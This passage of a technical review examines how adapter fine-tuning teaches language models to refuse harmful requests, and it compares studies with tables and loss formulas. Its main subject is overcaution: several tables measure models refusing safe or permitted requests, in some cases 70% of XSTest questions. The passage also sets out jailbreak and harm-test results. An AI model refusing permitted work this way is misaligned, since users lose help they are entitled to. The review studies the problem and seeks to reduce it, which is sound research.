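KL = sum over possible next tokens t of p₀(t) × log(p₀(t) / p(t))

where p₀ is the original model's probability and p is the probability from the model in training. Suppose the original model has a 0.9 chance of starting an answer and a 0.1 chance of starting a refusal. If training moves both to 0.5, the penalty is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2) ≈ 0.37. If nothing changes, it is 0. An adapter makes p₀ easy to compute, because the software can switch the adapter off for a moment instead of loading a second model.

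Training on refusals alone had raised over-refusal on XSTest to 74% by epoch 4. The next table shows how adding permitted requests changed the results after 12 epochs. The three rows for trained models are averages over two random seeds. "Nearby permitted requests" are harmless political requests on the same subjects as the forbidden ones.

| Training data | Political manipulation refused | Nearby permitted requests refused | Safe XSTest questions refused | Unsafe responses on general harm tests |
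|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | not reported | 2.0% | 26.3% |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and general requests with the model's own answers | 76.0% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Refusals, general requests with another model's answers, and nearby permitted requests | 74.8% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

The general requests nearly eliminated refusals on XSTest, but the model still refused almost a third of the nearby political requests. Adding nearby requests to the training set corrected that.

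The general requests were about 5,000 permitted requests from SafeChain. When the refusals came from single attempts, replacing SafeChain's answers with Qwen3-8B's own answers lowered XSTest over-refusal at epoch 4 from 15.2% to 5.2%. When the training set also had general refusals attached to the failed requests, the same replacement lowered over-refusal from 25.2% to 4.4%. Unsafe responses increased modestly.

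WildGuard had checked the model's own answers but not SafeChain's, so the two sets differ in both source and checking. The checking probably mattered less, because it made no significant difference to the nearby political requests, whose answers all came from Qwen3-8B. The loss may explain why the source matters. It trains the model to keep its predictions unchanged along an answer's text, not to copy the answer. If the text is unlike anything the model would write, the training may do little to protect its usual answers.

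FakeHarm, which López-Ávila and colleagues built for this study, has 11,955 harmless requests of 18 types that look dangerous. For example, some use "shoot" about a video game or "liquidate" in a business context, and others mention morphine in a chemistry course. WildGuard removed 157 requests that it classified as harmful and another 63 that Qwen3-8B had not properly answered. Adding the rest to the refusals in the training set sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest, and worked better than adding SafeChain's requests and answers.

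This comparison favours FakeHarm, which has more than twice as many examples as the SafeChain set and includes all ten of XSTest's request types among its 18. The results would be more convincing on a test with different types of request. The paper is also inconsistent about unsafe responses, which fell according to its text but rose from near zero according to a figure caption. A rise is more plausible, since refusal-only training had left almost no unsafe responses to remove.

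**Boundary pairs.** A language model made the nearby requests by turning each harmful request into a pair on the same subject, one forbidden and one permitted. In one pair, the permitted request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the forbidden one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious. Many developers would allow both, so the line between them reflects the particular refusal policy used here rather than a general idea of harm.

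In a separate experiment, López-Ávila and colleagues added 4,986 of the permitted partners to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. At epoch 4, refusal of permitted requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusal of forbidden requests fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model therefore refused 443 fewer permitted requests and 64 fewer forbidden ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, this trade is worthwhile as long as answering a forbidden request is less than about seven times as bad as refusing a permitted one.

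The benefit did not extend far beyond these pairs. In another version of the experiment, including the partners in training lowered refusal of nearby permitted requests after 12 epochs, from 53.0% to 4.6% on Qwen3-8B and from 82.0% to 28.7% on R1-Distill 7B. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2% for Qwen3-8B and rose slightly for R1-Distill 7B, from 18.0% to 19.2%.

Some of the improvement may come from a shortcut. In both example pairs in the paper, the permitted request is a question and the forbidden one is an instruction to argue for something. If most pairs follow this pattern, the model could tell permitted requests from forbidden ones by sentence form, without considering their purpose. One of the two permitted questions also refers to a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened. WildGuard checks only whether the model refused, so it would not penalise an answer that accepted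 the false premise. A developer who generates pairs automatically should read a sample of them.

All these experiments concern politics. Most used one random seed, but a second seed on three of the training sets changed the refusal rate on nearby permitted requests by at most 6.5 points, much less than the boundary pairs did.

Adding permitted requests also removed most of the improvement on the three general harm tests. Unsafe responses rose back to about 20%, compared with 26.3% before training. The adapters had trained only on political refusals, so their near-perfect score without permitted requests probably came from refusing too many requests of every kind. A developer who also wants the model to refuse, say, weapons requests should include them among the forbidden examples. *ThinkSafe*, whose self-generated refusals covered general harms, reported about 5.6% unsafe responses on the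 same three tests with Qwen3-8B, and only 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest.

### A ready-made source of borderline requests

Developers can take some of their borderline requests from published datasets. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides 15,000 for training and 1,100 for testing, in 44 categories that range from violent crime to medical advice. For each request, a language model extracted people, places, objects and ideas from a toxic prompt in an existing dataset. A second model used them to write a harmless request that sounded unsafe, then revised it in response to criticism from a third. The request stayed in the dataset only if at least one of four other models refused it and a final judge classified it as harmless. People also checked the test requests.

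Zhang and colleagues trained five base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. They do not say whether they used LoRA. The first two result columns show the share of permitted requests the model answered fully or in part, and the third shows the share of harmful requests it handled safely.

| Model and training data | FalseReject answered | Hard OR-Bench answered | StrongREJECT handled safely | MMLU |
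|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general only | 57.4% | 44.6% | 99.4% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, with FalseReject | 98.8% | 64.7% | 99.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general only | 65.5% | 53.3% | 99.4% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with FalseReject | 99.2% | 77.5% | 100% | 68.6% |

Over-refusal fell without any measured loss of safety, unlike in the other studies. The improvement was about 20 to 24 points on OR-Bench but 34 to 41 on FalseReject's own test, so part of it came from learning to handle that dataset's particular style of request.

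Answers may have become less complete without lowering the scores, because the scoring accepts partial answers that leave out dangerous content, for both harmful and permitted requests. A model that gave a cautious partial answer to everything could therefore score 100% on all three tests. FalseReject's training answers have a similar form, in that they distinguish the safe and unsafe readings of a request, answer the safe one and warn about the other. The results show that the models refused less, but not that users got complete answers.

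These cautious answers can also make a model safer. After training on 12,000 general reasoning examples, Llama 3 8B handled 38.3% of StrongREJECT prompts safely. Adding 1,300 FalseReject requests, with answers that reasoned about safety, raised this to 100%, even though the added requests were all meant to be harmless.

Developers should remove any requests their own policy forbids before using FalseReject, because its categories include legal advice and the promotion of political beliefs, which some products may need to decline. Zhang and colleagues also used prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench as source material, so anyone who trains on FalseReject and tests on either benchmark should check for overlap.

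### Building a group of four requests

For example, the policy for the civics tutor described earlier forbids manipulating voters but allows factual questions and ordinary help with elections.

| Kind of request | Invented example | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Write three text messages that scare elderly voters in our town into staying home on election day. | Refuse |
| Permitted partner | Write three text messages that tell elderly voters in our town how to get a lift to the polls on election day. | Write the messages |
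| Dangerous-looking but harmless | How did the challenger destroy the mayor in last night's debate? | Discuss the debate |
| Ordinary | Explain how compound interest works. | Explain it |

The forbidden request and its partner are both instructions to write three messages to the same voters about the same election, so the model has to use the purpose to tell them apart. If the training set had only the forbidden request and the question about interest, the model could fit both by refusing anything about elderly voters. The debate question teaches the model that the word "destroy" alone is not enough reason to refuse, and the question about interest helps preserve the model's answers to ordinary questions.

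Other groups of requests should use questions and longer, disguised requests, so that no single form is always paired with refusal. One permitted partner for each forbidden request is a reasonable starting point, because Gupta and colleagues got a large improvement with that ratio. López-Ávila and colleagues needed only about one partner for every six or seven forbidden requests, but they also used a loss that kept the model's answers close to its original ones.

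The developer should measure over-refusal separately for each kind of permitted request. If the tutor answers the debate question but refuses to write the messages about lifts, the training set needs more permitted partners. If the tutor writes the messages but refuses the debate question, more partners probably won't help, since López-Ávila and colleagues' boundary pairs hardly changed XSTest results.

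## How should the refusals be written and learned?

A model trained on refusals that all open with the same stock phrase learns to refuse too readily. In the clearest experiment, dropping the phrase and keeping only the reason for refusing nearly doubled the share of safe questions that sound alarming that one model answered. Reasoning models usually lose less reasoning ability when trained on refusals they wrote themselves than on refusals another model wrote. Penalising changes to the model's answers on permitted requests also helps, and computing that penalty takes little compute with an adapter.

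### Stock phrases and reasons

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided each refusal into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and a reason. They trained the base models of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B with QLoRA, using rank-64 adapters on every linear layer. Each training set had 1,024 Alpaca instructions and 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' data, where 89% of responses already had a refusal statement followed by a reason. The requests were the same in every set, and a larger Llama model rewrote most of the responses into the different forms of refusal.

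The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. OKTest, like XSTest, contains safe questions with alarming words. The last two columns cover tests of plainly worded harmful requests.

| Form of the training refusals | XSTest safe questions answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench fulfilled | MaliciousInstruct fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal in the middle of the reason | 58% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
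| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |

Reasons alone also beat the usual form on the other three models, by 24 to 28 points on XSTest. Specific reasons worked better than general ones. For a request about counterfeiting, "Counterfeiting money is illegal" was a better target than "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

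The thank-you result is the most informative because thanking the user isn't a refusal, yet it did almost as much harm as the apology. A likely explanation is that when all 256 safety responses start with the same words, the model can reduce its loss by producing those words whenever a prompt contains an alarming word such as "kill". If the response starts with a reason, even its first words depend on the request.

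Kim and Kim tested this by adding the refusal statement only to responses whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of safe "shoot" questions the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the shares for "drug", "kill" and "steal" barely changed. The effect was less specific for safe questions about money, where the share fell from 60% to 42% whichever of the other four words they chose, and to 36% when they chose "money" itself.

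One-sentence reasons, about as long as the stock refusals, kept most of the benefit on all four models, so length does not explain the results. Adapters don't explain them either, because the pattern also appeared when Kim and Kim put a few example responses in the prompt instead of training the models.

Using reasons alone made the models only slightly less safe. On MaliciousInstruct, it raised compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 6% on Llama and from 0% to 6% on Mistral. When GPT-5.1 replaced a Llama model as the judge, reasons alone and the usual form differed by at most 3 points, and neither was consistently safer. Average compliance on four harder safety tests, including jailbreaks, was nearly equal (20% for reasons alone and 21% for the usual form on Llama).

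Kim and Kim describe the effect on general capabilities as negligible, and the Llama averages over six tests are close, at 53.3% for reasons alone and 54.1% for the usual form. But within those averages, MMLU fell from 52.3% to 46.5%. On Mistral, MMLU rose from 46.6% to 50.9%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so these gaps are too large to be sampling error. Since they go in opposite directions, they may come from variation between training runs or from changes in how the models format answers.

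A reply that only gives a reason may leave the user unsure whether the model has declined, and a search for refusal phrases would miss it. A developer could have the model first give a reason that names the act, then refuse. The civics tutor might say that scaring elderly voters into staying home is voter intimidation, that it won't write the messages, and that it can write messages about lifts to the polls instead. Kim and Kim did not test this combination, but each part helped separately.

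### Refusals the model writes itself

A developer can also get the refusals from the model being trained. *ThinkSafe*, by Lee and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. Put an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. Sample a response, including the chain of thought.
2. Sample answers to permitted requests without the instruction.
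3. Discard every response that LlamaGuard-3 labels unsafe.
4. Remove the instruction and train an adapter to give the remaining responses to the original requests.

The instruction makes a compliant model write refusals it would otherwise rarely write, and the training teaches it to write them without the instruction. The filter checks only for safety, so it would not catch a refusal of a permitted request.

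Lee and colleagues took their requests from SafeChain, whose original responses came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They compared the two sets of responses with DirectRefusal's fixed refusals and STAR-1's 1,000 examples, which a larger model wrote. Below, "unsafe" is the average share of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

| Training data | R1-Distill 8B: unsafe | XSTest refused | Reasoning | Qwen3-4B: unsafe | XSTest refused | Reasoning |
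|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7% | 29.8% | 0.8% | 74.5% |
| DirectRefusal | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9% | 24.2% | 32.0% | 74.3% |
| SafeChain | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1% | 41.5% | 2.0% | 73.9% |
| STAR-1 | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5% | 24.9% | 6.8% | 74.6% |
| *ThinkSafe* | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 77.2% |

On Qwen3-4B, the self-written responses gave the best safety and reasoning. On R1-Distill 8B, they preserved reasoning but left the model less safe than STAR-1 did.

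The comparison with SafeChain uses the same requests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of which model wrote the responses, because only *ThinkSafe* told the model to refuse. A better test gave the refusal instruction to two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill 1.5B, and trained each on the other's responses. Both got worse at reasoning, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points. Some of that loss may be because its new teacher was worse at reasoning. But R1-Distill got worse even though its teacher was better, so training on unfamiliar responses seems to be harmful in itself.

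Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason to prefer the model's own responses. Suppose a share a of the model's responses to a request pass the safety filter. For any set of target responses r that all pass,

KL(r ‖ p₀) = −log a + KL(r ‖ p₀⁺)

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another, p₀ is the original model, and p₀⁺ is the original model's passing responses in their original proportions. If a quarter of its responses pass, the first term is 1.39 no matter who writes the targets. The second term is zero only if the targets follow the model's own passing responses. The refusal instruction makes some refusals more common than others, so *ThinkSafe* reaches zero only on permitted requests. The result concerns how close the targets are to the original model, which does not guarantee that training on them preserves reasoning.

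The refusal instruction may not always be necessary. Without it, *ThinkSafe*'s data hardly changed Qwen3-8B's safety. But Lee and colleagues had sampled five responses to each request and kept the request only if all five were safe. A request that the model answers safely half the time would pass this filter only 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so most of the training data covered requests the model already refused. Gupta and colleagues also used refusals the model had written without instruction, but they kept requests that sometimes got harmful responses, and their adapters became safer.

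Refusals for training reasoning models should usually include the reasoning. Removing it from *ThinkSafe*'s refusals lowered R1-Distill 8B's average reasoning score from 67.6% to 64.1% and made the 7B and 8B models less safe. Qwen3-0.6B became slightly safer without it but also lost reasoning ability.

### Refusals from a stronger model

Developers can put more of their policy into refusals by using a stronger model to write them. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) combined requests from existing safety datasets and generated reasoning that refers to written safety policies. They then used GPT-4o to score the results and select 1,000 examples. They report that safety improved by an average of 40% on four tests, while reasoning fell by an average of 1.1% on five.

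Other teams' results from training on STAR-1 vary widely. Lee and colleagues' R1-Distill 7B model still gave harmful responses to 47.9% of StrongREJECT after this training, and refused 2.4% of XSTest's safe questions. For the same model and data, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, report 0.3% harmful responses and 34.4% refusals on those tests. Before this training, the model scored about the same in both studies, so the tests are probably comparable. Lee and colleagues' training may have changed the model less, perhaps because it adapted only the query and value matrices. *ThinkSafe*'s safety lead over STAR-1 on Qwen3-4B may therefore reflect a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues found the two equally safe on that model, though *ThinkSafe* had less over-refusal and slightly better reasoning.

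A compromise, which Xie and colleagues call distribution-grounded refinement, is to have the target model restate the stronger model's refusals. They used the original refusal if the restatement ran past 5,000 tokens or mentioned the rewriting task.

Besides the DirectRefusal experiments described earlier, they fully finetuned s1.1-7B on STAR-1 and on R1-ACT, a set of 959 examples with a fixed structure for assessing harm. Before training, the model averaged 57.8% on reasoning.

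| Dataset | Reasoning, original responses | Reasoning, restated responses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | +30.2 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | +21.2 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | +3.4 |

Xie and colleagues attribute the gains to familiar wording, but variety could also explain them. Every DirectRefusal example has the same one-line thought, and restating it 1,000 times produces many different versions. STAR-1's longer reasoning was probably more varied to begin with, and it gained least from restating. Kim and Kim's 15 varied refusals also reduced over-refusal, although the target models had not written them. Having a different model do the restating could separate the two explanations.

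A model can learn to refuse from very few examples. After full finetuning on ten examples from STAR-1, s1.1-7B responded safely 98.2% of the time, about the same as after all 1,000. But it answered only 30% of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 49% after the full set. With R1-ACT, which includes permitted requests, it answered 81% of the safe questions after training on the full set and 44% after training on ten harmful examples. A larger set is therefore useful mainly for teaching the model when not to refuse.

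### Staying close to the original model on permitted requests

Ordinary SFT uses cross-entropy, the loss given at the start, for refusals and answers alike. The alternative for permitted requests is forward KL, the penalty that López-Ávila and colleagues used. The combined loss is

L = sum over harmful requests of −log p(refusal | request) + λ × sum over permitted requests and positions of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

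where p is the model in training, p₀ is the original, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With an adapter, one model supplies both p₀ and p, because each adapted layer computes

output = Wx + s × (α/r) × BAx

where s switches the adapter on or off. The software runs each permitted example with s = 0 to record p₀, then with s = 1 to get p, and updates only A and B. With full finetuning, the developer needs a second copy of the model, about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, or has to save p₀ in advance.

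Cross-entropy and forward KL are closely related. If the original model writes the answers, then for each next token t, on average,

−log p(t) = KL(p₀ ‖ p) + entropy of p₀

and the entropy doesn't change during training. So SFT on self-written answers already minimises forward KL, but with noise. Suppose the original model would start an answer with "The" 60% of the time and with "A" 40% of the time. An SFT example that starts with "The" pushes its probability towards 100%, and only other examples that start with "A" balance this. Forward KL aims at 60% from every example. When training starts, B is zero, the two models are identical, and the penalty exerts no push at all. If another model wrote the answers, SFT pushes towards that model's habits from the first step.

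Lee and colleagues tried a forward KL penalty on permitted requests with Qwen3-0.6B. The reasoning average rose from 44.0% to 45.5%, slightly above the original model's 45.0%. Their combined score for unsafe responses and over-refusal, where lower is better, improved from 29.7% to 26.4%. The gains are small and come from one very small model, but the penalty added little to the total time, which rose from 3.05 to 3.45 hours including data generation.

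### Training on responses as the model changes

All these methods fix the training responses in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new ones, and a grader scores them. The usual algorithm here is GRPO, which samples several responses to a request and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of four responses are safe and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the safe ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes the safe responses more likely and the others less likely. If all four comply with a harmful request, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request, so developers often start by training on some supervised refusals.

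On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues' GRPO run averaged 45.7% on reasoning, almost the same as *ThinkSafe* with forward KL. Its combined safety score was worse (37.0% against 26.4%, where lower is better), and the run took 21.3 hours. Their reward covered only safety and format, and a better reward might have produced a better model.

On-policy self-distillation gives the model more guidance by training it to match a full set of next-token probabilities at every position in a response it wrote. These probabilities come from a copy of the model that has the refusal instruction. With an adapter, the developer could get this copy by turning the adapter off and adding the instruction. In Lee and colleagues' test, this method came close to *ThinkSafe* with forward KL but took 37.2 hours.

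Liu and colleagues found two problems with it. When the model has already written a long harmful opening, the copy often fails to steer the response back to safety. Also, most of the large differences between the two sets of probabilities concern style or grammar. Their version, EOPSA, keeps responses short until the copy can reliably steer longer ones back to safety. It trains only at positions where the copy would turn towards caution, such as by writing "But" where the model would write "The". On Qwen3-1.7B, this meant training on about 7 tokens per response instead of 654.

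Their results cover several methods on the same tests. "Unsafe" is an average over four tests of harmful requests, and over-refusal is an average over XSTest and OKTest.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B: unsafe | Over-refusal | Reasoning | R1-Distill 7B: unsafe | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 0.2% | 62.8% | 54.8% | 1.4% | 66.7% |
| STAR-1 | 11.7% | 22.8% | 57.3% | 8.0% | 29.2% | 66.3% |
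| *ThinkSafe* | 20.5% | 2.6% | 60.3% | 29.6% | 4.2% | 64.8% |
| GRPO | 16.3% | 13.4% | 60.0% | 14.6% | 8.2% | 65.7% |
| Self-distillation | 16.5% | 6.8% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 66.1% |
| EOPSA | 8.9% | 6.2% | 61.7% | 3.9% | 14.6% | 66.7% |

EOPSA did best on safety and reasoning in tests run by its creators. *ThinkSafe* refused harmless requests least often but also gave the most harmful responses. On R1-Distill 7B, STAR-1 preserved reasoning slightly better than *ThinkSafe*, so training on a stronger model's responses does not always reduce reasoning ability more. The table compares data and objectives, not adapters with full finetuning.

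*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) uses the most elaborate recent recipe. It begins with full finetuning on 100 prompts from STAR-1, then applies GRPO with four rewards. These are for reasoning that assesses the risk, reasoning and answers that are free of harmful content, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice in the reply. The recipe also drops requests that the model already handles easily, because they produce little training signal.

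To protect reasoning, they train on maths, code and general problems at the same time and compare two gradients, g_s for safety and g_r for reasoning. If the safety update would make reasoning worse, they remove the conflicting part:

new g_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] × g_r

Suppose the safety gradient is g_s = (1, −1) and the reasoning gradient is g_r = (0, 2). Their dot product is −2 and ‖g_r‖² is 4, so the new safety gradient is (1, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (1, 0), which no longer opposes the reasoning gradient. This guarantees protection for reasoning only when steps are very small, and larger steps can still damage it.

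On R1-Distill 7B, the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak rose from 53.2% to 98.4%, while the average over five general tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. One of those tests, the coding test LiveCodeBench, fell much further, from 39.8% to 33.7%, so the method did not eliminate the safety tax. Leaving out the gradient correction lowered MATH-500 by 2.5 points and LiveCodeBench by 1.2, which suggests that the correction helped modestly.

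Reinforcement learning also needed permitted requests to limit over-refusal. Without them, the SAVeR² model refused 42% of XSTest's safe questions. Adding requests from FalseReject lowered this to 10%, compared with 3% for the original model. The SAVeR² model still refused 39% of FalseReject's test requests after training on similar ones.

Sun and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 1,024 processors. Their results show that reinforcement learning for refusal can work at that size, but not whether an adapter could learn as much from the same rewards.

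### Matching activations instead of words

SafeReAct uses adapters but no target refusals. Its paper, *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026, NeurIPS 2025), starts from the idea that reasoning training suppresses a model's safety behaviour without erasing it. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt cut R1-Distill 8B's harmful responses on AdvBench from 29% to 1%, but also lowered its GSM-8K score from 88% to 77%.

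Removing the weights that mattered most for reasoning but not for safety made the models much safer, while removing a random 20% of the weights did not. Part of the improvement could be lost competence, since a damaged model may write harmful answers that are less useful. But together with the prompting result, the experiment suggests that the models could still recognise and refuse these requests.

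The damaged model then serves as a guide. SafeReAct trains rank-16 adapters so that on harmful requests, the activations of every fifth layer match those of the damaged model with a safety reminder added to its prompt. On ordinary reasoning problems, they should match those of the original model. At step t of T, the loss is

L = c × [(1 − t/2T) × mismatch on harmful requests + (t/2T) × mismatch on reasoning problems]

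where c is a constant. Training starts with all the weight on safety and ends with equal weight on both.

Li and colleagues compared this with rank-16 adapters trained on SafeChain's responses plus some reasoning examples. JailbreakBench is a set of harmful requests.

| Model and training | Harmful responses, JailbreakBench | GSM-8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B, original | 33% | 88% | 81% |
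| R1-Distill 8B, SafeChain | 27% | 63% | 66% |
| R1-Distill 8B, SafeReAct | 0% | 87% | 80% |
| R1-Distill 14B, original | 23% | 94% | 85% |
| R1-Distill 14B, SafeChain | 7% | 81% | 75% |
| R1-Distill 14B, SafeReAct | 0% | 94% | 84% |

The refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions, measured by matching responses against a list of phrases, rose by no more than 2 points. The method also worked on a medical model, where harmful responses fell from 66% to 6%, though accuracy on MedQA fell from 77% to 74%.

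The safety figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench to decide how many weights to remove, so it was not an independent test, and their main tests did not include disguised requests like those in WildJailbreak. SafeReAct also depends on behaviour that the model already has. It would be a poor way to teach the civics tutor's policy, because the model probably has no hidden tendency to refuse targeted political messages.

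### Does the response source matter more than the rank?

For long responses with reasoning, the source of the responses probably matters more than the adapter's rank. The SafeChain adapter for R1-Distill 8B had a rank of only 16, yet the model lost 25 points on GSM-8K. Qwen3-1.7B lost nearly as much reasoning ability when it was trained on another small model's responses. Mou and colleagues found that changing the rank had only a slight effect.

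Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained adapters on DirectRefusal's short, fixed refusals, and Mou and colleagues trained theirs on short refusals from GPT-4. Most of these models kept nearly all their reasoning ability, even though they had not written the refusals themselves. Unlike a long SafeChain response, which can teach the model to reason differently about everything, a short refusal contains little of another model's way of reasoning.

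Training settings can matter as much as either. R1-Distill 8B lost less than 2 points on GSM-8K when Lee and colleagues trained it on SafeChain, compared with 25 points in Li and colleagues' experiment. If Lee and colleagues used an adapter for this baseline, it had twice the rank of Li and colleagues' adapter but changed far fewer matrices.

Only Xie and colleagues tested different response sources with different training methods. Restating the refusals raised the reasoning score by 30 points under full finetuning, and switching to a rank-16 adapter raised it by another 10. This suggests that the response source mattered more than the training method, although the two methods used different learning rates. The adapter trained on the original refusals learned nothing, so we can't tell from it how much restating helps an adapter.

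None of these studies varied both the source of the responses and the rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied only the rank, as did Mou and colleagues, while Lee and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Kim and Kim varied the responses at a single rank. The best rank may depend on the responses, since imitating another model's long reasoning probably takes a higher rank than restoring a refusal the model could already write. By Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory, any rank beyond what the task needs erases old skills.

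## Can adapters handle different policies and later changes?

Adapters can teach a model to decline requests for reasons other than harm, and developers can update them as new attacks appear. But the refusals often cover less than intended. A model trained to stay within its assigned task may still answer kinds of off-topic requests that were absent from its training data, and a model trained to refuse in conversation may still open the web page that a harmful request points to. Researchers have also found ways to change a policy without retraining, such as adjusting how readily a model refuses or generating an adapter for a chosen set of rules.

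### Staying on topic

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied how to make a model decline everything outside its assigned purpose while still doing its own job well. A shop's chatbot, for example, has no reason to write Python, even if the code is harmless. López-Ávila and colleagues' political policy separated allowed from forbidden requests within one topic, whereas this kind of policy forbids everything outside the topic. It therefore covers nearly all possible requests, while a safety policy forbids only a small share.

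Yunis and colleagues sorted tasks from a public collection into categories such as summarization, sentiment analysis and program execution (working out the result of a described function). In each experiment, the model had to accept some categories and reject others, usually with 2,048 training prompts to accept and 2,048 to reject. The target response to every rejected prompt was "I cannot answer that."

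They compared a plain system prompt with several kinds of training. SFT and DPO work as described earlier. A third method, circuit breakers, changes the model's activations instead of teaching it a reply. If h₀ stands for the original activations and h for the new ones, the loss is

L = a × ‖h − h₀‖² (on accepted prompts) + b × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) (on rejected prompts)

where a and b change during training. The model keeps its usual activations on its own tasks, while its activations on rejected prompts turn perpendicular to the originals, which breaks its answer. A fourth method, the probe, leaves the model frozen and trains a small classifier on its activations to decide whether it should answer. Every method that changed the language model used rank-16 adapters, so the study can't show whether full finetuning would do better or worse.

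The table gives refusal rates for two assistants built on Mistral-7B. The text assistant accepts six categories of text classification and writing tasks, while the maths assistant accepts school arithmetic and program execution. Each learned to reject the other's tasks during training, so the unseen tasks are general question answering and Alpaca's everyday requests.

| Method | Text: own tasks | Text: off-topic, seen | Text: off-topic, unseen | Maths: own tasks | Maths: off-topic, seen | Maths: off-topic, unseen |
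|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| SFT | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| SFT, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 26% | 100% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | 4% | 100% | 93% |

SFT almost eliminated mistaken refusals, but the text assistant still answered 72% of the unseen off-topic requests. Models trained only on harmful requests and refusals had the opposite problem and refused too broadly. Here, half of the training examples were accepted tasks and the rejected ones came from a few categories, so a model could fit the data by refusing only requests that looked like those categories.

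Circuit breakers refused far more of the unseen requests. They also refused the assistant's own tasks exactly as often as the system prompt alone did, probably because the loss preserves the model's behaviour on accepted prompts, including its mistakes. SFT trains on good answers, which corrects those mistakes. On a rough 0-to-1 measure of answer quality, the text assistant scored 0.46 after SFT and 0.25 with the prompt alone.

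These rates are approximate. SFT's 28% had a spread of 16 points, and its 52% had a spread of 25. Some Alpaca requests also ask for a summary or a story, which the text assistant arguably should provide, so its target should not be 100%. Yunis and colleagues counted refusals by matching strings, which is less of a problem than usual because all the training refusals had the same wording.

The variety of rejected requests mattered more than their number. SFT improved greatly as Yunis and colleagues added more rejected categories, while circuit breakers had an advantage when there were few categories. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. A developer should collect a few examples of many kinds of off-topic requests rather than thousands of one kind.

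Rank had a substantial effect in some of these experiments. DPO kept improving as the rank rose, while circuit breakers did best at a medium rank. Circuit breakers also resisted adversarial prompts better, but their results could change drastically with slightly more or fewer training steps. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with SFT or a probe when varied data is available.

### Questions without an answer

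An assistant that answers from documents should decline when the documents don't contain the answer. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an adapter that teaches this to Granite 3.2 8B, an IBM model. With five retrieved passages per question, the adapter recognised more of the unanswerable questions but also declined more of the answerable ones. It raised a combined score by 7%. The score for each question is

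- 1 if the question is unanswerable and the model declines
- the answer's faithfulness to the passages, from 0 to 1, if the question is answerable and the model answers
- 0 otherwise

Whether such an adapter helps depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Suppose an adapter raises correct refusals from 50% to 80% and lowers the share of answerable questions it attempts from 95% to 85%, while faithfulness stays at 0.8. The average score rises from 0.63 to 0.74 if half of the questions are unanswerable, but falls from 0.73 to 0.69 if only a tenth are.

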